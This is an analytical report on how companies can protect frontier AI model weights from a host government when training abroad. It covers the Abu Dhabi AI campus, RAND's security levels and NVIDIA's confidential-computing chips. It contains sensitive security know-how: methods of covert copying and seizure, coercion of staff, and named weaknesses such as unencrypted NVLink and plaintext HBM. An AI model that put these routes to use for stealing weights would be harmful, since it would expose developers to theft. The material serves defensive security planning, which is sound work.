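# Protecting frontier model weights from the host government when training abroad

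## What a host government could take, and how

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, and training one takes a very large data center. American companies may build more of these abroad. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), electricity supply, permits and local opposition slow construction in the United States, while several other countries offer abundant energy, fast approvals and subsidies. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A company that trains a model abroad keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, in a data center that the local government, called the host government, can enter, search or seize.

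Companies have three main technical ways to keep the weights from the host government. They can use chips that protect data even while processing it. They can encrypt everything on disk and hold the keys in the United States. Or they can do most of the training abroad and finish the model at home, so that the final version is never stored in a foreign country.

Brookings, a Washington policy institute, distinguishes four risks of building abroad: theft, jurisdiction, dependency and physical vulnerability. An intelligence service, a criminal or an employee could steal weights, chips or software. Under local law, a government may have the power to order a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and even close allies have their own legal and intelligence frameworks. Dependency grows slowly, and because a data center is expensive to relocate, the host gains leverage it can use in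 a later dispute. Data centers can also be physically attacked. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East.

A remedy for one of these risks may do nothing for another. Encryption does not stop a drone attack, and a company that withholds its finished model from the host still depends on the host's electricity. Theft and jurisdiction are the risks that can give the host the weights, and they overlap when the host is a government, since a court order can obtain the same file a thief would steal. Brookings has not yet estimated how likely any of this is. Its August paper sets the agenda for a series due over the following nine months.

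### Weights and checkpoints

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, arranged in huge matrices. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a thief would target the weights first because they condense the data, research and computing that went into the model. The computing alone reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only chips to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. These prices are for models that have long been surpassed, but they show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than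 to make one. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, that a thief can also strip out the safety training the owner added.

Training requires a company to guard more than one copy of the weights, which is harder than guarding a single copy, because large clusters break down often. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a 91% probability that a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run the training, will break down within a three-hour period, counting GPU failures alone. Each failure forces the whole job to restart, so engineers save the model's state at intervals. Each saved state is called a checkpoint.

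*Checkmate* (2025) describes how a training system usually saves a checkpoint. During computation, the weights sit in the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The system copies them out, along with the optimizer states (running statistics the training algorithm needs to continue), and writes the copy to a more durable medium. Copies are often kept in several places. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that keeps small, frequent checkpoints in the memory of the same server and its neighbours for quick recovery, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage. *ZOCheck* (2026), which covers fine-tuning, notes that a copy in server memory survives a software crash but not the loss of the server, so a background process also writes it to disk. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that, during a training run on 504 GPUs, a small number by frontier standards, use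 of the shared storage holding the checkpoints grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days.

During training, a model's weights exist at once in HBM, in ordinary server memory, on disk and on the cables between machines, and some of these copies are older than others. In a large cluster each chip usually holds only a slice of the model, so a host that seizes one server may get only a fragment. The checkpoint store holds all the slices, so it is probably the most attractive target in the building. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route, because a thief who finds one does not have to get past the defences around the original.

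Checkpoints have had less attention than finished models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with specialists, counts intermediate checkpoints among assets as sensitive as those used in inference, the running of a trained model for users. But it observes that efforts to protect data during processing have so far concentrated on inference. The protections available to a site that trains models abroad are therefore less developed.

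### Stored, moving and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, distinguishes data at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (being processed). A checkpoint is at rest on a disk, in transit on its way to another server, and in use once a chip loads it and resumes training.

Ordinary encryption protects weights well at rest and in transit, because someone who copies the disk or taps the cable gets nothing readable without the key. It fails for data in use because a chip has to multiply and add the actual numbers, and a scrambled weight gives a meaningless product. The machine must therefore decrypt the weights first, which requires holding the key at least briefly, and whoever controls the machine can try to read the weights or the key. *Confidential computing*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, links the growing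 importance of this gap to organisations moving their processing out of their own data centers and losing direct control of their data. Training abroad is an extreme case of this loss of control, because the host government has power over the data center.

Confidential computing is meant to close the gap. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines it as protecting data in use by computing inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

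A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* summarises the common design, in which a memory encryption engine encrypts data before it goes to memory and decrypts it only when the processor needs it. An administrator who controls the operating system then sees only encrypted data. NVIDIA has brought the same idea to its AI chips, though the details differ.

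Attestation lets a remote party check that the TEE is real. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* describes it as a signed proof that the hardware and firmware have the correct configuration. The chip measures its own software at startup and signs the result with a key locked in the hardware, so the remote party can verify the signature without trusting the server. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes doing this before the owner releases any sensitive data.

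Key release uses that check to decide whether a server gets an encryption key. Suppose the encrypted checkpoint is on a disk abroad and the key is in a vault in Virginia. A server that wants to resume training sends its attestation to the vault. If the signature is valid and the software matches an approved version, the vault sends the key, encrypted so that only that server's TEE can open it. Otherwise the vault doesn't send the key, and the checkpoint stays unreadable.

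But attestation describes only how a chip is configured, and someone can attach a probe to the board of a perfectly configured chip. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips do not try to defend against physical attacks. Gekker and colleagues see a similar weakness in TEEs on conventional processors, which they say were not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. A host government can be such an adversary, and it can gain physical access to the chips.

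### How the host differs from a hacker

A remote hacker has to find a way into the owner's systems, stay unnoticed, and send a very large file out over a network the owner monitors. The file's size helps the defender. Frontier weights already ran to terabytes in 2024, and RAND reports that some experts want to cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At one megabit per second, two terabytes would take about 185 days to send. Other experts told RAND that such caps are ineffective and get in the way of normal work. Even if caps do work, they only limit theft over a network and would not stop an agent from carrying a drive out of the building.

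The host government's simplest tool is a legal order. The government can serve it on the American company, or on the building's local operator, a telecoms firm or an equipment supplier. RAND notes that governments sometimes compel suppliers by law or reach secret agreements with them. If the order goes to one of these other firms and forbids it to discuss the order, the owner of the weights may never find out.

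A host government could also coerce the people who work at the site, and unlike a criminal, it can legally jail them. RAND adds that attackers pressure relatives too, citing accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. An engineer whose parents live in the host country would find it hard to refuse. An intelligence service can also train its own candidates and wait for the data center to hire them. RAND ranks this among the more expensive methods, but it would cost less in a country where the operator recruits locally anyway.

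Control of networks and power may give the host little direct access to the weights. It can tap every cable that crosses its territory, but if the encryption is good, it gets only scrambled data. Cutting the power stops the training and reveals nothing. The greater worry is that an outage could lead staff to weaken their own security. RAND describes operations in which attackers disrupt an important service, expecting staff to bypass their defences in the rush to restore it, for instance by connecting debugging equipment to a system that should stay isolated. A government that controls the grid connection could cause that kind of emergency at any time.

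Physical entry matters most. RAND finds that an attacker who can touch a machine can usually turn that into access to what it holds. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the intruder can leave behind a device that waits for a legitimate user to enter a password or load a key. More specialised teams attack the hardware itself by drilling into chips, disturbing their timing, or freezing memory with liquid nitrogen so that keys stay in it long enough to extract. The risk of arrest and heavy penalties normally deter outsiders, but in the host country the host government makes the arrests, and its fire inspectors and customs officers have ordinary reasons to enter.

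Intelligence services can combine these methods. They can place an employee, tap a line and time a power cut for the same night. They can also act away from the site, since every engineer who flies in to service the cluster carries a phone and a laptop across the host's border. States often get into travellers' devices at airports, according to RAND, and capable services do the same in hotel rooms. Press reports said that the contents of a laptop belonging to Carlos Gutierrez, then US commerce secretary, were copied during a trip to China in 2007.

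### Covert copying and open seizure

The host can use these means in two ways, and the owner's safeguards perform differently against each.

In covert copying, the host secretly obtains the weights while the site keeps running as normal. RAND cites a burglary in which attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record what people type, at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. At a data center, a contractor who replaces failed drives might use similar access to copy an encrypted checkpoint from one of them, while a device hidden in a server captures the key needed to decrypt it.

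To steal the weights secretly, the host needs access and a way to get either the key or the unencrypted weights. It also needs its own chips elsewhere, because running the stolen model on the owner's machines would reveal the theft. The owner might notice a log entry that matches no scheduled job, a drive missing from the inventory, or a server that restarted and then failed its attestation, but there may also be nothing to notice. RAND says that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, so a lack of warning signs is weak evidence that a site is safe. A host that has succeeded once can also return for each better checkpoint.

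In open seizure, the host takes over the site and accepts that the owner will know. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country and held at gunpoint any employees who resisted. Taking over the site requires no technical skill, but the government must be willing to bear the consequences. RAND expects a military takeover to do the host enormous harm and probably to provoke serious retaliation.

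The owner notices at once and can refuse to release any more keys and stop sending software or new weights, while the US government decides what else to do. But the host now has the disks and the chips, with enough computing power to run any weights it can read, and it has no deadline. Encrypted checkpoints are useless to it without keys, but it may be able to recover material that was in use when the soldiers entered, such as weights in HBM and keys in the memory of servers that were still switched on.

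A safeguard that depends on the owner's reaction, such as refusing to provide keys, can therefore work well against a seizure but do nothing about a copy the owner never learns about. Hardware that is merely slow and awkward to break into may stop an agent who has twenty minutes alone with a server, but fail against a laboratory that has two years to work on a seized one.

Seizure and covert copying can overlap. Copying under a secret court order is lawful but still covert, because the site keeps running and the owner does not know. A host could also do both, secretly collecting encrypted checkpoints for months and then seizing the machines in the hope of finding the keys.

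### RAND's five security levels

The field measures protection against this kind of theft on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each security level (SL) is defined by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
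| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber services, standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

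SL5 is meant to resist the most capable states, but RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Confidential computing first appears in the scale at SL4, and the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step, though not yet ready for production.

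In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft standard it issued in March 2026 takes its target from RAND's scale.

RAND has since extended the scale, but the 2024 benchmarks still apply to weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), published on 20 July, applies the same method to research ideas and techniques, which leak more easily than weights because people can pass them on in conversation. It reprints the 2024 definitions of the five levels and five classes of attacker, and describes its new levels as building on the old ones.

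RAND's scale fits a host government badly, and RAND comes close to saying so. Most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign government trying to take weights secretly. It warns that companies will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. The table estimates the people and money an outsider would need for an attack. Inside its own borders, a government with middling cyber ability can get entry to the building, legal cover and access to the cables for almost nothing. RAND attributes some of these resources only to the attackers at SL4 and SL5. Most of the analysis also doesn't cover open seizure.

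## The Abu Dhabi AI campus: who controls the site and what is promised about weights

The largest AI campus that American companies plan to use outside the United States is in Abu Dhabi. Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled it on 15 May 2025, along with a framework for cooperation between their governments. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover 10 square miles and have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build it and operate it with American partners. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power. Lennart Heim of RAND estimated, in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*, that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips.

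The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that costs $30 billion, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Its first 200 megawatts missed the third-quarter 2026 date given in UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the two buildings for this capacity were complete, and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation. The campus therefore probably holds no frontier weights yet, and the companies still have time to decide how to protect them.

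### Serving or training

The published plans for Stargate UAE describe serving models to users. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promises ChatGPT for the whole country and capacity that could serve users within 2,000 miles. The partners' joint announcement, in DC Post MEA's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, mentions "low latency inferencing", which means fast answers for people nearby. In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

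None of this rules out training. The cluster will use Nvidia's GB300 systems, which can train a frontier model as well as run one, and OpenAI's announcement contains no commitment to train or not to train models there.

Serving a model abroad is not obviously safer than training it there. Training exposes a series of unfinished checkpoints, but serving requires keeping the finished model on local chips for as long as customers use it. Finishing a model at home therefore achieves little if the company then sends the finished version to Abu Dhabi. Serving does have some advantages, since it needs no optimizer states or growing store of checkpoints, and the protections for data in use are more mature for inference than for training.

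American model weights are probably already in the UAE. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that its data centers there, which are separate from Stargate, give customers access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless Microsoft routes those requests to another country, the weights must be on its chips in the UAE.

### Who controls each layer

G42 owns most of Khazna, the company developing the site, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, hold minority stakes. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Tahnoon's private investment firm is G42's parent company.

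The electricity is also Emirati, since the state company Ewec is the only supplier in Abu Dhabi. Ewec will buy the output of a new gas plant at Al Dhafra. The plant will power data center projects, according to The Asset, though not necessarily this campus.

| Layer | Who controls it | Side | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Owner not published; the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base | Emirati jurisdiction | The Straits Times |
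| Power | Ewec, the sole supplier | Emirati | The Asset |
| Building | Khazna, majority-owned by G42 | Emirati | MEED |
| Servers | Nvidia supplies them; owner not published | Unclear | DC Post MEA |
| Cloud operation | OpenAI and Oracle | American | DC Post MEA |
| Staff | Employer not published | Unclear | None |
| Models | OpenAI, for its own services | American | OpenAI |

As operators, OpenAI and Oracle should be able to decide what software runs on the cluster and monitor its logs, but they depend on an Emirati company for building access, cooling and power. A government that wants to enter a data center quietly usually has to order or persuade the landlord, which in Abu Dhabi is a company controlled by the national security adviser. Nothing public suggests that the UAE intends to copy anyone's weights, but if it tried, it could skip several of the steps that RAND describes for a foreign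 intelligence service.

Ownership of the servers matters because it affects who handles repairs and what happens to old drives. If G42 owns the servers, its technicians would normally replace failed parts and take the old drives out of the building. If OpenAI or Oracle owns them, it can insist that every old drive be destroyed on site.

Staffing is a similar gap. The UAE relies heavily on foreign workers, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent studied in the country. Many of the technicians will probably need the host government's permission to live there, whoever employs them.

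The models are the most clearly American layer, but OpenAI also has business with the host. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that regional funds were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Investing gives a fund no right to the weights, but a company that needs the host's money may be slow to accuse it of wrongdoing.

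Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors. Just Security expects this to give Washington more oversight of the firm, but the campus would remain subject to Emirati police and courts.

### What the published terms cover

The published terms contain almost nothing specific about weights. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* refers to "joint commitments" to protect technology but does not list them.

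The chip licenses of November 2025 are just as vague. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, which Just Security estimates is enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. The statement describes the conditions only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concern weights.

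The Emirati side has given more detail. G42 places American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security rules developed with both governments. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) promised regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both states. G42 lists access controls, personnel screening, continuous monitoring and segregation. It also plans a "common operating picture", which would continuously show where each American chip is and whether its use is authorized. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* includes "AI models" among the things the partnership secures but names no measure for securing them.

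These controls are sensible against outsiders and dishonest employees but weaker against the host, because G42 runs them and the Emirati government helps oversee them. The right to audit a server hall also gives officials a reason to enter it.

In July 2026 the United States gave up much of its leverage over new chip shipments. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, allows UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive advanced AI chips without a license. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do so until 6 April 2027, when they will need new approval unless they have become American companies. The rule also clears eight American firms, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, but it contains nothing about protecting weights.

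Just Security argues that chips can now arrive without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments, and that weights may become harder to protect from cyber theft because Washington has less visibility and legal authority. The rule covers only government agencies and listed companies, so Just Security goes too far in calling Emirati access "near-unfettered". But the rule does remove one practical obstacle to covert copying, because Emirati agencies can now openly buy the separate chips they would need to run a stolen model.

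Microsoft's separate agreement with G42 bears more directly on weights. Microsoft says the agreement binds both companies to meet or exceed US standards in areas including cybersecurity, physical security and technology transfer. In May 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that a later phase might involve sending weights to the UAE. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024) carries the interview, in which Smith described one option as a "vault within a vault", meaning a physically separate part of the data center with restricted entry that would hold the chips and weights. Such a vault would keep out most contractors, but not a government with a warrant or soldiers.

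### Chips in China and weights in Abu Dhabi

The Trump administration defended the campus by citing verification and American operators. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser at the time, argued that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach could easily prevent the diversion of chips to China. He added that AI hardware is too large to smuggle in a briefcase like diamonds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Washington would authorize advanced data centers in the UAE only if they worked with US-approved operators and cloud providers, such as Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI.

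Sacks's argument works for chips, because an inspector can count them, but it fails for weights. A few terabytes of weights fit on drives small enough to carry in a briefcase, and copying them leaves the originals in place, so a later count would not reveal the copying.

Lutnick's condition does more to protect weights, since an American operator may notice an intrusion and has strong reason to report it. But the operator's employees and machines are still within the host's reach. The July 2026 rule also does not apply that condition to chips that Emirati agencies buy for themselves.

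About six months before the campus deal, two researchers warned that model weights would be harder to protect abroad. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure adequately if companies built abroad. Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, said it would be a lot easier for China to steal models trained abroad, partly because US intelligence is less able to investigate and prevent theft there.

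Mahmood and Pilz spoke before G42 had described its controls for the campus, and they were thinking mainly of Chinese theft. Pilz's reason is even stronger if the host government steals the weights. American investigators could expect some help from the Emirati police with a Chinese intrusion, but hardly with a case against the Emirati government.

Most of the official assurances concern chips reaching China or Chinese firms using them remotely. Success in preventing those is little evidence that the weights are safe from the host. The common operating picture could correctly show every chip in place and running authorized work while an Emirati agency copied a disk containing the weights.

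### Legal promises

Some Gulf proposals would exempt foreign data from local law. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator opened for consultation in 2025, would let a foreign state's law govern data in designated data centers, chiefly under agreements between the two governments. G42 offers a similar arrangement called Digital Embassies, in which governments would agree in advance whose law governs systems hosted abroad, according to AAP's *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies and Greenshield to Make AI Sovereignty Portable*. The Commerce Department's summary of the 2025 framework mentions no such agreement for the campus. A government that grants an exemption can also repeal it or secretly ignore it, and its own courts are unlikely to stop it, so enforcement has to come from outside, for instance from Washington cutting off further chips. Microsoft can seek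 financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries, but its contract binds G42 and not the Emirati state. These remedies also depend on someone discovering the breach, so a legal promise may discourage an open order, such as a demand for encryption keys, more than it discourages covert copying.

### The Iranian strikes and the dispersal plan

In March 2026, Iran damaged three Amazon facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Just Security reported that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

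In September six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would probably continue on the original site with extra protection against air attack. The rest of the 5 gigawatts would probably go to a network of data centers across the country, some underground. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final design.

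Dispersal is reportedly meant to help the computing capacity survive missile attacks, but it would also make the weights harder to guard. A company that serves the same model from ten sites normally keeps at least one full copy of the weights at each, so the model is only as secure as the worst-guarded site. Every new site also adds technicians, contractors and spare drives.

Encryption and attestation are fairly easy to extend to more sites, since a key vault in Virginia can check a server in Fujairah as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. Finding enough trusted guards and engineers for every site is much harder. A company could limit the problem by keeping its best model at one or two sites and running less capable models at the others, but it would lose some of the resilience that spreading out was meant to provide.

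Spreading the servers across several sites may help a little against open seizure. Soldiers would have to enter every site at nearly the same time, or staff at the sites they reached later could switch off servers and wipe keys from memory. The host would also get less computing power from each building it seized.

Defending the campus against Iran could also give the host government more opportunities to reach the machines. The redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and if Emirati forces operate them, soldiers will have a reason to be at the fence every day. After a missile strike, staff would leave and rescue crews would enter. If a drive then went missing, the owner might never learn whether fire had destroyed it or someone had taken it.

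## NVIDIA's confidential computing: how it shields weights in use

NVIDIA supplies the chips for Stargate UAE. Its H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first GPU to support confidential computing. Blackwell came next, and Vera Rubin is the newest generation. In all three, confidential computing is supposed to ensure that the site's operator handles the weights only in encrypted form, even though the operator controls the building, the servers and the software that starts them.

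The GPU can only do this if the server's main processor (CPU) has its own TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

### From the disk to the chip

Take one block of weights from an encrypted checkpoint on a disk abroad. It has to reach a GPU before training can resume.

The operator's software starts a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory to keep the operator from reading it, using a key that is unique to that machine and disappears when the machine shuts down.

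The operator also switches the GPU into confidential mode, which takes effect after a reset. According to NVIDIA, the firmware on an H100 then wipes the GPU's memory, sets up a hardware firewall, and only then opens the connection to the CPU. The GPU runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, traces the order in which the GPU's processors start. A small security processor starts first and checks the firmware of the processor that manages the GPU. A third processor, designed for confidential computing, starts after that.

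NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, then performs a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the GPU, which gives both the same secret without revealing it to anyone eavesdropping on the connection. They derive all their session keys from this secret. The keys that Gu and colleagues list for an H100 total 44, because each channel, and usually each direction within a channel, has its own.

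At this point the driver could still be connected to a fake GPU, and attestation is meant to rule that out. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into every GPU at the factory. The GPU uses it to certify a second key, which signs a report with 64 records, each containing a cryptographic fingerprint of a piece of firmware or configuration. A verifier checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and that the fingerprints match published reference values. The verifier can run on the server or at NVIDIA's remote attestation service. The remote service is the better choice for a site abroad, since NVIDIA warns that a local verifier may rely on out-of-date revocation data.

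NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* adds that the remote service checks evidence from the CPU and the GPU together before the virtual machine receives any secrets. Once both pass, the owner's vault can send the virtual machine the checkpoint's decryption key.

The confidential virtual machine then reads the block from the disk, decrypts it in private memory, and encrypts it again with a session key it shares with the GPU. It puts the encrypted block in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach and the operator can read. The GPU's copy engine, the hardware that moves data, fetches the block over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. The copy engine confirms that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it, and puts it in a protected region of the HBM. From then on, the GPU calculates with the decrypted numbers.

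*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), explains why recording and resending these messages doesn't work. Both ends keep a counter that goes up with every message and feeds into the encryption. If someone resends an old message, the counter no longer matches and decryption fails.

A new checkpoint follows the same path in reverse. The weights only pass through the virtual machine's private memory, but they stay in HBM throughout training, so HBM is the place to attack.

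On an ordinary server, an administrator can read GPU memory through a window the GPU opens on the PCIe connection. In confidential mode, the firewall closes most of that window. The GPU also disables its debugging port and the performance counters that might reveal what it is computing. The server's remote-management controller, which normally gives technicians almost complete access, can read only basic information about the card's health.

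Confidential computing slows model serving only slightly. In NVIDIA's tests of a large Qwen model on Blackwell chips, it reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%. These results are weak evidence about training, where chips exchange far more data.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The generations differ mainly in which connections they encrypt and how many GPUs they can protect as one group.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
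|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers; direct link encryption is still arriving | Encrypted |
| NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted in hardware | Encrypted |
| HBM | Plaintext behind a firewall | Very probably the same | Unclear |
| GPUs in one protected group | 1, or 8 with NVLink exposed | Up to 8 | 72, with 36 CPUs |
| Late 2026 | Available | Available | In full production, according to NVIDIA |

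Hopper's confidential mode originally covered one GPU per virtual machine, which is too few to train a frontier model. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which covers eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them but leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. This is a serious gap in training, because GPUs that each hold a slice of the model often have to send those slices to one another, and on a Hopper server the weights then cross the circuit board unencrypted.

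Blackwell closes the gap with encryption hardware built into NVLink, but software support lagged. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described groups of eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's (2025) release notes from the same month listed support for only one B200 per virtual machine. A user later reported in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked with the 590 driver. NVIDIA now describes the feature as supported on both the B200 and the B300.

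That delay is a reason for caution about Vera Rubin. StorageReview and VentureBeat, covering its launch in January 2026, called it the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, with every bus encrypted. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production, but that does not guarantee that customers can already run large training jobs on it with every protection switched on. These descriptions also come from the launch and NVIDIA's marketing, not from outside tests like the one IBM and Ohio State ran on the H100.

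Stargate UAE is due to use GB300 systems, so the first cluster on the Abu Dhabi campus probably cannot run the protections described here, at least not as NVIDIA documents them. The white paper requires an Intel or AMD CPU with a TEE, but a GB300 rack combines 72 Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's own Grace CPUs. *Supported Platforms*, NVIDIA's list for its confidential container software, includes the eight-GPU HGX B200 and B300 servers but no GB300. And if Vera Rubin is the first rack to have system-wide protection, the GB300 rack does not have it. NVIDIA may support the GB300 in some other way, so a company planning to train on the campus should get a written answer on this before it relies on confidential computing.

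Even 72 GPUs are a small fraction of a frontier training cluster, which has tens of thousands, so the groups have to exchange data over a network. A feature called GPUDirect RDMA lets network cards read GPU memory directly, but the August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode. The data therefore has to pass through the confidential virtual machine, and software has to encrypt it before it leaves the server, which slows training.

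According to the same release notes, NVIDIA's software could not yet replace session keys automatically in Hopper's eight-GPU mode or on Blackwell. The risk this creates grows with the length of the training run. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with physical access could record encrypted traffic and try to break it or recover the key, and a host government could record for months. Users of Hopper's eight-GPU mode can get new keys by restarting the virtual machine, which is a minor inconvenience because large training jobs have to restart often anyway.

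### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

Published accounts disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues write in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that the B100, an early Blackwell chip, introduces HBM encryption. Jain, Go and Mahajan write in *CloakLM* (June 2026) that NVIDIA's confidential computing on both Hopper and Blackwell controls access to HBM but leaves the weights there in plaintext.

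Neither paper reports a test of this. Chrapek and colleagues ran their GPU experiments on an H100 and noted that no cloud provider yet offered the B100 in confidential mode. They cite no source for the claim about the B100's memory.

NVIDIA's documents favour Jain and colleagues' account. The company says outright that the H100's HBM is not encrypted, because it considers memory inside the chip package safe from everyday physical attack tools. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Blackwell encrypts NVLink but never mention HBM encryption as a feature. A reference to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories" is ambiguous, but it comes from a passage about operators who cut off power and could easily mean the keys that protect data on its way into and out of GPU memory.

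The release notes are better evidence. In them, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, encrypts traffic to that memory. The entry for the B200, which has its HBM inside the package, contains no such statement. If the B200 also encrypted its memory traffic, it would be odd for NVIDIA to mention this only for the RTX card, since the B200 is built for much larger AI systems. The difference also fits NVIDIA's reasoning about the H100, since external memory has exposed wiring that an attacker can probe and HBM does not.

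So a B200 very probably holds its weights in plaintext, and a B300 probably does too. For Vera Rubin, "every bus" might include the path between GPU and HBM, but StorageReview's description mentions only the CPU, the GPU and NVLink.

Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted makes little difference against an attacker who uses only software, because the firewall is the barrier in either case. If a firmware bug let the attacker past the firewall and they could make the GPU read its own memory, the GPU would decrypt any encrypted data for them.

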